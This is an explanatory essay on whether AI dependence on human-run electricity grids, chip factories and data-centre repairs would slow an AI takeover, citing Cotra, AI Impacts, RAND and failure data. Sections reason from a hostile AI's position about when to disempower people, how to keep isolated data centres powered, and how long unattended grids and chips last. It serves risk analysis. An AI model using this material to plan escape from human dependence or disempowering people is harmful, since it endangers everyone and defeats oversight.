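# Would AI takeover be slow because industry depends on human labour?

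## The claim that AI systems would need people

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive it. AI systems run on computer chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers that draw electricity from a grid. People build, operate and repair all of this. Some writers conclude that an AI system hostile to humanity would need people for years or decades, so a takeover would either be slow or destroy the AI system along with its victims. Others answer that robots, hired or coerced workers, or new ways of manufacturing would shorten or remove the delay.

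The dispute is about future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios says AI would first have to improve at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list does not include making chips or mending power lines, and the two sides disagree, roughly, about whether it should.

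### The argument in premises

The argument from dependence runs as follows.

1. AI systems need electricity, working chips and a steady supply of repairs and spare parts.
2. At present people supply these things, through power companies, chip factories, mines, transport firms and many other trades.
3. Machines that could do all of this work do not yet exist in sufficient number or quality, and building them would take years or decades.
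4. An AI system that killed the people it depends on, or lost their cooperation, before such machines existed would stop running.
5. An AI system with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.
6. So an AI system with long-term goals would keep people alive and working until machines could replace them, and a takeover would be slow.

Few people dispute that AI systems need power and chips, or that people now provide them. The disagreement is about how long it would take to replace those people and what a capable AI system would do in the meantime. This is typical of the field. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models together to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, including those behind 209 conclusions about existential risk. It found that opposing speakers disagree about forecasts and about what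 causes what, but seldom about current facts.

The premises, if true, support only one of the conclusion's two claims, that a far-sighted AI system would keep people alive and working. The other claim, that the takeover would be slow, follows only if takeover means getting rid of people or of the need for them, because people could lose all their power and still be alive and working.

### Three tasks and three end points

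Supplying an AI system involves three tasks of very different difficulty, all discussed in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026). The first is to keep existing equipment running, which means operating power stations, cooling data centres and fixing what breaks. The second is to replace equipment that wears out, which requires chip factories and all of their suppliers. The third is to add more equipment, if the number of AI systems is to grow. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares upkeep to the way a living body holds off decay. She writes that with hardware like today's, AI systems would have to operate swarms of robots to maintain their power supply and data centres.

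These tasks would become necessary at different times. An unattended power supply would presumably fail first. Chips last longer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, estimates that a GPU, the type of chip on which most large AI systems run, lasts about five to seven years. At that rate, a stock of chips of mixed ages would lose between a seventh and a fifth of its chips each year. An AI system that could keep the power on but could not make chips would therefore dwindle over several years instead of stopping at once. Growth can wait longest, and its early stages may need no factories. Cotra suggests that AI systems could begin by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Those savings would eventually run out, and further growth would then require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers,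 etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centres and power stations.

The speed of a takeover depends just as much on what counts as its end. Disempowerment means people can no longer decide their future or win back control, though they may still be alive and working. Self-sufficiency means AI systems and their machinery could keep running if everybody died. Extinction means everybody has died.

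Dependence on human labour does not establish that disempowerment would be slow, in the sense that people would keep control for a long time. Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep a firm hold on it while people still did key physical tasks. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, makes a related point in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) with the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. About 1,150 people died there, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country, and the country surrendered. The example shows that a country can surrender after a small share of its people are killed. It is a weaker guide to what an AI system could achieve, because Germany had an army in the country, and a program with no soldiers or robots would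 need another way to enforce its demands.

When applied to self-sufficiency, "slow" refers to the years that would pass before enough capable machines existed to run mines, grids and factories. An AI system that meant to outlast humanity would have to become self-sufficient before it killed the last people. It would also have little reason to rush because, as the Existential Risk Observatory points out, an AI system already in control could bring about extinction over any timespan it chose.

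The delay before AI systems can do without human labour begins when firms start to automate the relevant industries, which may be long before any AI system turns against people. Suppose companies spend fifteen years automating power plants and chip factories for ordinary commercial reasons, and hostile AI systems act in the sixteenth. The takeover could be sudden even though automation was slow, because most of the delay passed before anyone knew there was a conflict.

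### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed her milestone in January 2026 because she found the usual one, artificial general intelligence, too vague to be worth arguing over. She defines a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. She includes the physical infrastructure: the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

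This demanding standard requires upkeep, replacement and growth, and Cotra means growth by orders of magnitude, until the AI systems reach hard physical limits. They would have to find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can damage power grids. She expects all this to require new science. A population of AI systems that only maintained itself at a constant size could survive but would not meet her definition.

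Cotra stresses that her definition depends on deployment as well as capability, meaning how much of the work people have actually handed over to machines. She imagines AI systems good enough to run the whole chain of production, in a world where people still build and service the power plants. If everyone in that world died, the AI systems might be unable to build and deploy robots in time to save the grid, although she allows that they might find an inventive solution. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar test for artificial general intelligence in 2025.

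She regards it as an advantage that the milestone includes deployment, because this reveals where she disagrees with people who expect adoption to lag by decades. Once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and the manufacturers of chip-making equipment to race to automate, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years.

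Cotra's case for a short lag is strongest for the firms she knows best. AI developers already automate their own research as aggressively as they can, and she guesses that chip designers do the same. The case is weaker for grid operators, mining companies and makers of industrial chemicals, which have different habits and regulators. She replies that AI companies could integrate vertically by buying or building the lagging parts of the supply chain. That is possible, but it takes capital and time, and the length of the lag would again depend on heavy industry rather than software adoption. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do occasional tasks and nobody can tell how irreplaceable they are.

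Cotra thinks an AI system that tried to take over the world in the near future would be trying to become more self-sufficient. It could do this partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret. Observers could watch for signs that a system was trying to become more self-sufficient.

### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

AI Impacts gives the starkest version of the dependence argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, who in 2022 compared defeat by a powerful AI system to all humans dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died in a society like the present one, nobody would be left to run the power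 grid, make its spare parts or replace GPUs as they wore out. The GPU supply chain has only a few key firms at each step, spread over different parts of the world, and engineers pass on much of the knowledge it requires through apprenticeship. AI Impacts concludes that an AI system that killed all humans would therefore destroy itself too.

AI Impacts grants that a sufficiently capable system might work all of this out for itself, but argues that it could not be confident without testing its abilities first, and that killing everyone before then would risk its whole future on untested skills. Even robots with hands as good as human ones would not guarantee these skills, since most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

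An obvious objection is that the AI system would test its skills before acting. AI Impacts replies that it is hard to tell whether a superintelligent system is lying about its aims, but much easier to tell whether it is manufacturing semiconductors or running its own electric grid. This reply is persuasive if the AI system practises on its own initiative, but much less so if Cotra is right about commercial incentives, because firms would then pay for the practice. They would teach robots to service chip-making machines and repair power lines, measure how often the robots failed, and correct the failures. People would know about the tests, but few would see a reason to stop them.

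AI Impacts also considers an AI system that enslaves skilled workers, or persuades them to help, until it has learned what they know. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than winning over a small hand-picked group, because the system would need all of the relevant people, and they live all over the world.

Another objection is that an AI system without long-term goals might not care whether it doomed itself. AI Impacts concedes that its argument does not apply to such a system, and adds that it is not obvious that advanced AI would have long-term goals. But without long-term goals, the usual reason for expecting an AI system to kill everyone is also weaker. Survival and control over resources help with almost any long-term goal, so systems with very different goals would all seek them, which writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. A system without long-term goals might still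 commit something like murder-suicide, which happens among humans, and AI Impacts still treats this as a danger, though a lesser one.

One commenter on the post agreed that an AI system would need a habitable, populated Earth for some time, and thought it an interesting question how long. But the commenter complained that AI Impacts had overstated the problems because it had not tried to solve them from the AI system's position by looking for partial fixes.

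AI Impacts treats the danger of acting early as decisive, but waiting is also dangerous. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Let *q* be the probability that an AI system could restore its supplies after killing everyone now, and *w* the probability that it would keep its position through the years of waiting, without discovery, shutdown or a rival. If it cares only about its long-run survival, it does better to wait only when *w* is larger than *q*. At present *q* must be close to zero, so waiting is clearly better. But *q* rises as firms automate more of industry, and the dependence argument does not guarantee that *w* will stay above it.

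An AI system could also raise *w* directly by taking control while leaving people alive and at work. This would remove much of the danger of waiting without the danger of killing the workforce. If a system needs people but sees them as a threat, its dependence on them is a reason not to kill them early, though it may if anything be a reason to disempower them early.

### RAND's study of extinction

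In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long record of work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They set aside whether an AI system would try to cause extinction and asked only whether it could, which meant killing every person and not just causing society to collapse.

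The team judged that nuclear war would not cause human extinction, because some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100 per cent lethality, though the main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

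The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report, whose conclusions are more tentative in places. The RAND team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario presents a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. The team found that greenhouse gases were a true extinction threat, but thought it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing extinction that way.

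The team inferred from these cases that an AI system would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. According to Scientific American, the team concluded that an AI system would fail without all four, but that someone could plausibly create a system that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

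RAND and AI Impacts give different reasons for including maintainers. AI Impacts argues that a far-sighted AI system would hold back because it would want to survive. The RAND team argues that the system would fail to cause extinction even if it did not care about its own survival, because extinction takes follow-up work after society has begun to collapse, including reaching communities that have isolated themselves. By that stage of a pandemic, according to the report as quoted by The Sociable, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down."

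The word "currently" limits the quoted judgement to infrastructure that people run, so automation would weaken it. The strength of the obstacle also depends on the weapon. The team lists independence from maintainers as a general requirement, but the greenhouse scenario seems to need it least, because the gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on heating the planet after every data centre had shut down. The Sociable lists the minimum capabilities for that scenario as large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective itself, and does not mention doing without people. An AI system willing to perish could in principle complete the decisive step while human workers still ran the chemical plants, provided it could hide what the chemicals were for.

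The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why a future AI system would limit itself to these three methods. It also disputes RAND's view that an AI could carry out a biological attack only if capable robots were widespread, since the system might hire or persuade people to help. Its main criticism is that RAND assessed how hard it would be to kill everyone, when taking control requires far less. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* called this moving the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately chosen to study extinction. The commenter is right about the study's scope, so the study is not evidence that people would keep control.

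### Two forecasts of the wait

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, contains the most explicit pair of forecasts of how long machines would take to replace people. Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has reported for years on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post she thought it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

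Cotra's reason is that companies are trying to automate physical production and software at the same time, demand for chips is strong, and AI systems are getting better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Lee's reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. He would allow ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable copies he thinks are necessary. They also disagree about the quality of robot hands, the unwritten know-how of chip workers, and whether very intelligent systems could use microscopic machines instead of robots.

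Neither number comes from a model. Lee says his is hard to pin down and rests on a strong intuition from watching robotics. His favourite example is a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but has not. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that lunch deliveries earn thin margins and that the financial case for automating a chip factory looks much stronger. Lee was unsure, since replacing the workers might save wages without making the factory run much faster. Cotra wants a detailed map of what people and machines do at every stage of the industry behind AI, so that forecasters could track how many people it still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and Lee did not dispute this.

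Cotra expects robots of some kind to take over more tasks in chip and power production over the next two or three years, and would conclude that things were going slowly if they did not. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

Cotra and Lee are forecasting full self-sufficiency, and they disagree less about weaker arrangements. Lee accepts that an AI model could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions while willing people with cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. His median of fifty years is therefore not an estimate of how long people would stay in charge. On that question, he says only that he hopes people would not put up with such an arrangement.

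## Electricity supply without operators

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and the reverse happens when they draw less. If the frequency moves too far from its normal value, generators disconnect to prevent damage.

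### Which parts are automatic

The fastest corrections have to be automatic because a grid's frequency can fall too quickly for a person to react. The heavy rotors of generators keep turning for a moment after a loss of supply. Engineers measure this inertia in seconds, and a grid with an inertia of *H* seconds stores enough energy in its rotors to supply full output for *H* seconds. If a grid with a normal frequency of *f* suddenly loses a fraction *d* of its supply, its frequency begins to fall at *fd*/(2*H*) hertz per second. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, gives 2 seconds as the inertia that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, recommends. With that inertia, the frequency of a 50-hertz grid that lost a tenth of its supply would begin to fall at 1.25 hertz per second. Governors increase the generators' output, and if that is not enough, relays cut off blocks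 of customers.

People in control rooms handle slower problems. NYISO, the company that runs New York State's grid, has seven operators on each shift, according to its *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020). They watch displays and direct generators and distributors so that supply matches the demand of nearly 20 million residents. NYISO's operations manager said in Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* that the job takes months of training, and that the software shows tens of thousands of data points, updated every six seconds.

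In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, NYISO thought its control-room operators so hard to replace that it moved them into trailers at its two control centres. According to *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), 31 operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers lived there for about eight weeks. Thirty-one operators is very few for a state the size of New York. Most of their work is reading screens and giving instructions, which an AI system could probably take over long before it could repair a power line.

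The operators also depended on workers in power stations and on the lines. IPPNY's *COVID-19 and the Power Sector*, from New York's association of power producers, records NYISO's view that power-station staff were also crucial to reliability and should be exempt from any travel restrictions. Ebbs (2020), in *To keep the lights on during COVID-19 emergency, power company workers sequester*, reported that American utilities were housing employees in power stations as well as control rooms. Outside the stations, crews mended lines and cut back trees as usual. Automatic switches can restore a line after a brief fault, such as a branch brushing against it, but people have to put a fallen line back up.

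### How long each kind of plant would run

Regulators require nuclear plants to staff their control rooms, so they have little reason to estimate how long a plant would run without operators. The times below are rough inferences from how each kind of plant works, and they optimistically assume that the surrounding grid stays stable.

| Plant | What would probably stop it | Likely time without staff |
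|---|---|---|
| Coal | Nobody moves coal from the yard to the boiler | Half a day to two days |
| Gas | A fault that nobody clears, or falling pressure in the pipeline | Hours to a couple of weeks |
| Nuclear | An automatic shutdown after a fault | Days to months |
| Hydroelectric | A blocked water intake or a mechanical fault | Weeks to months |
| Wind | Faults that stop one turbine after another | Weeks to months, with falling output |
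| Solar | Failure of the electronics that connect panels to the grid | Months to years, with falling output |

Coal plants have the largest gap between how long the fuel on site would last and how long the plant could use it. *Coal-fired power plants are well-stocked this year*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), put the national stock in mid-2025 at 124 million short tons, or about 93 days of use at about 1.3 million tons a day (95 days using these rounded figures). Stocks have since grown relative to use. For August 2026, EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives 125 days for plants that burn bituminous coal, mostly in the eastern United States, and 119 days for plants that burn subbituminous coal, mostly in the west. Regional figures range from 79 to 307 days.

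A plant that burns 10,000 tons of coal a day, roughly what 1,000 megawatts of output requires, would take 120 days to use up a yard pile of 1.2 million tons. But the boiler draws on bunkers inside the plant, and people driving bulldozers push coal from the pile onto the conveyors that fill them. Without the drivers, a plant with 8,000 tons in its bunkers would run out of fuel after about 19 hours, with nearly all of the pile still outside. Remotely driven bulldozers would therefore keep this plant running longer than adding another month's coal to the pile would.

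Gas plants avoid that problem because their fuel arrives by pipe, but most keep little or no fuel on site, so they depend on wells, processing plants and compressor stations that other people look after. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how freezing weather disabled both power plants and their supporting infrastructure when a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021. The state could not generate enough power to meet demand, and grid operators had to disconnect customers.

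A nuclear reactor is unlikely to stop for lack of fuel because it may hold enough for more than a year, though Canada's CANDU reactors take on fuel while running and would lose output much sooner. But reactors also need a stable grid. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, all four Spanish reactors that were producing power shut down automatically as the grid frequency fell, according to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) by CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator. Emergency diesel generators started automatically at every plant to keep the cooling systems running. One generator failed to start at the Trillo plant, which was shut for refuelling, and another took over without human help.

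That is a good record for automation, but only at stopping reactors safely. The reactors supplied no electricity while the diesels ran, and pumps still had to remove heat from the fuel. Even the backup systems sometimes need people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power(less) Plants* describes an accident that cut off a plant's outside power. The diesels started as designed, but the cooling pump did not connect to them, and operators needed 20 minutes to restore cooling. With staff present, backup can also last for days. The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama relied on it for five days in 2011 after a storm brought down transmission towers, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear miscalculation*.

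Hydroelectric stations come closest to running without operators. Gravity delivers the water, and companies already operate many stations remotely. Wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries either, but most connect through electronics that follow the frequency of an existing grid and switch off when that grid fails. Working panels may therefore supply nothing after a grid failure until somebody installs or reprograms equipment to set the frequency.

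### How soon an abandoned grid would fail

In online arguments about AI takeover, estimates of how long an unattended grid would keep running range from days to months. The longer estimates are usually based on how long a dam or a reactor could run by itself. The grid would probably fail much sooner than that, because the first plants to stop would upset the balance between supply and demand that the others depend on.

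A staff writer for The Straight Dope, a newspaper column that answered readers' questions, expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, as quoted in Isegoria's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* (2004). Most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours, apart from rare pockets near hydroelectric stations, and only a few sites would still have it after a week. The writer called this a guess, and the mix of power plants has changed a good deal since 2004. The coal arithmetic still supports a similar timetable, because coal plants across the continent would shut down within a day or two of one another, and gas plants might not fill the gap with nobody to call up the idle ones.

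Low demand can also endanger a grid, because voltage can rise if generators keep running. If everyone died, demand would fall as factories stopped and nobody used appliances. New York's operators faced a mild version of this in 2020, when the lockdown pushed daytime demand lower than they had ever seen it. NYISO says they had to shift their attention to keeping voltage within safe limits. High voltage also brought down the Iberian grid. The automatic systems that cut off customers during a shortage would not help, since removing more demand tends to push voltage up.

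A reasonable estimate, then, is that a large grid would last for days if people abandoned it without warning, though failure within hours would not be surprising. It seems unlikely to last for weeks except in places with their own hydroelectric supply. This supports the RAND team's judgement that the infrastructure AI now relies on would shut down as society collapsed. The estimate assumes that nobody is running the grid. An AI system that already ran the control rooms could cut demand, hold plants in reserve and respond to rising voltage, which would give it longer before physical faults accumulated.

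### What people did after the Iberian blackout

The April 2025 blackout is the best recent test of automatic and human control together. More than 50 million people lost power after a collapse that took less than 90 seconds, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the findings of a 49-member panel of European experts. The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse, because engineers had designed them mainly for power shortages.

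Human control did no better at that speed. In Spain, operators manually switch the shunt reactors that lower voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use just before the collapse, and operators could not connect the rest in time. The panel recommended automatic control for ordinary safety reasons, and each such change removes a task that an AI system would otherwise need people to do.

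Restoration was slower and depended much more on people. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with a few that do not, a procedure called a black start. They use those stations to energise small areas, gradually add customers and generators, and then join the areas together. A spokesperson for the industry association Eurelectric told Desmarais (2025), in *How engineers managed to get the power back on*, that "if the balancing is not nearly perfect, it can cause another outage".

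Portugal began with one hydroelectric and one thermal station and restored supply first in the areas around them, its grid operator REN (2025) announced that day. In Spain, the first substation came back at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, through the connection with France, according to Red Eléctrica. By 15:30 Spain had eight separate black-start areas running, according to Power Peak Digest. But attempts to restart the grid failed in several regions, and engineers had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. By seven, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of demand.

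CSN found that staff repeated restoration steps many times because their procedures assumed a local failure with a working grid nearby. The Trillo plant lost one restored line four times before the supply held that evening. Outside power took between 5 and 15 hours to return to the nuclear plants. Managers at some plants had difficulty finding relief staff, and telephone faults at power plants and local distribution companies slowed the wider restoration effort.

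It is hard to tell how much of this required manual work. Operators can open and close many switches remotely, and an AI system with working control links might have revised a bad plan faster than people telephoning one another over a failing network. Yet the expert panel also found that some black-start units were difficult to start, and that sort of problem tends to require an engineer at the machine. Conditions in 2025 were also more favourable than they would be in a world without people. France still had power, the equipment was largely undamaged, and thousands of trained staff came to work. An AI system might also be running on the electricity it was trying to restore, so it would have good reason to prevent a complete blackout instead of relying on recovery.

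### Supplying only a few sites

An AI system could keep a few data centres supplied from a few dams or solar farms without maintaining the whole grid. It could cut off homes, shops and factories, and shut down the plants it could not maintain. Grid operators already disconnect customers to protect the rest of the grid, as they did in Texas, and an AI system that did not have the goal of supplying those customers could go much further.

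The coal plant with 120 days of fuel could run for about a year at a third of its output, if machines could move the coal. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. It could run on 400 megawatts of solar panels, if they average a quarter of their maximum output, with about 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours of low light or darkness. Winter and cloudy weeks would require more of both. The AI system could manage with a much smaller supply if it did less computing at night or ran only a tenth of its chips.

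Such a system would be far better off if the equipment were already there. Almost every large data centre has batteries and diesel generators, but operators install them for emergencies and usually keep fuel for a few days at most. Plants that could carry the full load for months are much less common. Many builders have promised to power their own data centres, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. A skilled builder can finish a data centre in under a year, but new generation to match it could take a decade. Some companies shorten the wait with gas turbines beside the building. These make a site less dependent on the grid, but the gas still comes through a pipeline that other people run.

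The data centre's own technicians and contractors from the manufacturers usually maintain this equipment. A diesel engine needs new oil and filters every few hundred hours, or every few weeks if it runs continuously. Gas turbines need periodic inspection and replacement parts. Solar panels need the least maintenance and can produce power for decades, but the electronics and batteries connected to them wear out sooner. These jobs are much simpler than running a national grid, and a modest number of capable robots might be able to do them at one site. Without robots or people, the diesels would stop within weeks even if the fuel lasted, while a solar site might continue at declining output for months or years.

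Transformers are harder to replace. They raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for customers, and the largest weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers build these to order, and buyers can expect to wait at least a year or two even when the industry is working normally. Most transformers last for decades, so an AI system would be unlikely to need many replacements soon, and it could salvage some from parts of the grid it had abandoned. But a single failure could cut off a data centre that relied on one connection. Replacing the transformer would require road or rail transport, cranes, heavy vehicles, and people or machines to operate them. A careful system would have a spare installed while human crews were still available.

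## Data centres without technicians

A data centre with its own solar panels, batteries and spare transformer could survive the failure of the grid, but its computers would keep breaking. Technicians currently repair them. An AI data centre keeps its GPUs in servers, often eight to a server. When a GPU fails permanently, a technician shuts the server down, slides it out of its rack, unplugs the cables and sometimes the coolant hoses, and replaces the board that carries the GPU. A serious fault in the GPU's own memory usually means replacing the whole GPU, because the memory is in the same package as the processor. Technicians also replace ordinary memory sticks, power supply units, coolant pumps and optical transceivers, which are small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables.

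Software already does much of the diagnosis. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that looks for the server holding up a training job, the long computation that produces an AI model. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Some faults still needed engineers, who traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers in investigations lasting from several hours to several days. A capable AI system could probably take over these investigations, since they consist largely of reading logs and running tests, but it would need a person or a robot to fit a new part.

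### Interruptions and dead hardware

Published failure rates for AI data centres look alarming mainly because most count interruptions. In a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 per cent of them due to hardware. GPU memory caused 155 interruptions, devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections caused 122, the GPUs' computing circuits caused 50, network switches and cables caused 36, solid-state drives caused 30 and cooling caused only two. At that rate, each server causes a hardware interruption about once every eighteen months. If each of these interruptions had destroyed a server, roughly half the servers would have been gone within a year.

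Most interruptions do far less damage than that. *Leto* (2026), which describes a system for resuming interrupted training, distinguishes failures after which the same hardware can carry on from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large jobs it cites from ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73 per cent. Some of the remaining failures need only a reset, which software can often trigger.

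Older training runs had to restart more often. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 GPUs, it had to restart more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 14 restarts per 1,000 servers per day, six times the rate in Meta's newer job. However, *Leto* cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 GPUs have uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, perhaps because they have more memory.

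There are fewer figures for hardware failures that needed outside help. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many failures required repair by the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) on which software restarted interrupted jobs automatically. Broken servers, however, could not be repaired without the outside firms that serviced the accelerators, and waiting for them was the main limit on how fast servers were repaired.

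The best evidence on what people contribute is *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 855 days of records from a 1,168-GPU system at the University of Illinois. The average GPU server was available 99.5 per cent of the time, or out of service for about seven minutes a day. Throughout this period, engineers reset GPUs, rebooted servers and replaced GPUs that kept producing memory errors. One memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the GPU. An AI system that monitored its own hardware closely would avoid that kind of lapse, but faulty GPUs would still need replacing.

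Network problems caused three of the eight system-wide outages during the study, the file system caused two, maintenance caused two, and a tornado caused one by disturbing the power supply. GPU errors caused none, so the equipment that all the servers share may be a greater danger to an unattended site than the GPUs are.

Large clusters also fail often even when their parts are reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives Alibaba's failure rate for the links between servers and switches as 0.057 per cent a month, which is less than 1 per cent a year. But *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average (43,800 hours divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes). Conventional training stops whenever any part fails. Running a finished model is much less vulnerable, because each copy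 needs only a few GPUs or servers and the other copies can continue when one stops. An AI system that gave up training new models could therefore tolerate many scattered failures.

### Project Natick

Microsoft has run a data centre without technicians, though it was not designed for today's AI chips. In June 2018 its Project Natick team lowered a steel cylinder about 12 metres long to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 36 metres down. According to Microsoft, the cylinder held 864 standard servers in 12 racks, in an atmosphere of dry nitrogen, and drew 240 kilowatts from the Orkney grid. Seawater carried away the heat. The team designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance. Nobody could open it for repairs, so servers that failed were taken offline.

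The team raised the cylinder in July 2020. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of its 855 servers (0.7 per cent) had failed in 25 months, compared with eight of the 135 (5.9 per cent) that Microsoft ran on land. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reported at the time that eight of 864 servers had failed. DatacenterDynamics' later count fits better with Microsoft's statement that the undersea failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land.

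Microsoft attributed the difference mainly to the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to the absence of people bumping into components. DatacenterDynamics also credits the steady temperature of the sea. If Microsoft was right about the bumping, technicians cause some of the failures they are there to fix, so the loss rate in a staffed data centre overstates what the rate would be in a sealed one.

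The numbers are small, however. If the expected number of failures was six, three or ten would not have been surprising. Two years is also too short to show how the servers would have aged. Each server used only about 280 watts on average, whereas a server with eight modern GPUs can use around 10 kilowatts. Removing that much heat from a small space usually requires liquid cooling, which adds pumps, hoses and seals that can fail.

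Microsoft has since abandoned undersea data centres. TechSpot's *Microsoft ends Project Natick underwater data center experiment* quotes Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's data-centre division, as saying that the project worked but that she is not building any more undersea centres. The experiment is still fairly strong evidence that a well-sealed set of ordinary servers can run for two years with almost no losses and no repairs. It is much weaker evidence about power and cooling, because people ran the grid and the sea did most of the cooling.

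### How fast a stock of chips would shrink

Suppose a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them. The share still working is 1 - *f* after one year, (1 - *f*)² after two, and (1 - *f*)^*t* after *t* years.

Of Microsoft's servers on land, 5.9 per cent failed in about 2.1 years. This is an annual failure rate *f* of about 2.9 per cent, since (1 - *f*)^2.1 = 0.941. If GPUs failed at the same rate, 87 per cent of them would still work after five years and 82 per cent after seven. AI Impacts' lifetime of five to seven years implies a much higher failure rate, about 14 to 20 per cent a year.

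| Basis for the yearly loss | *f* | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, on the seabed | 0.33% | over 99% | 98% | 97% |
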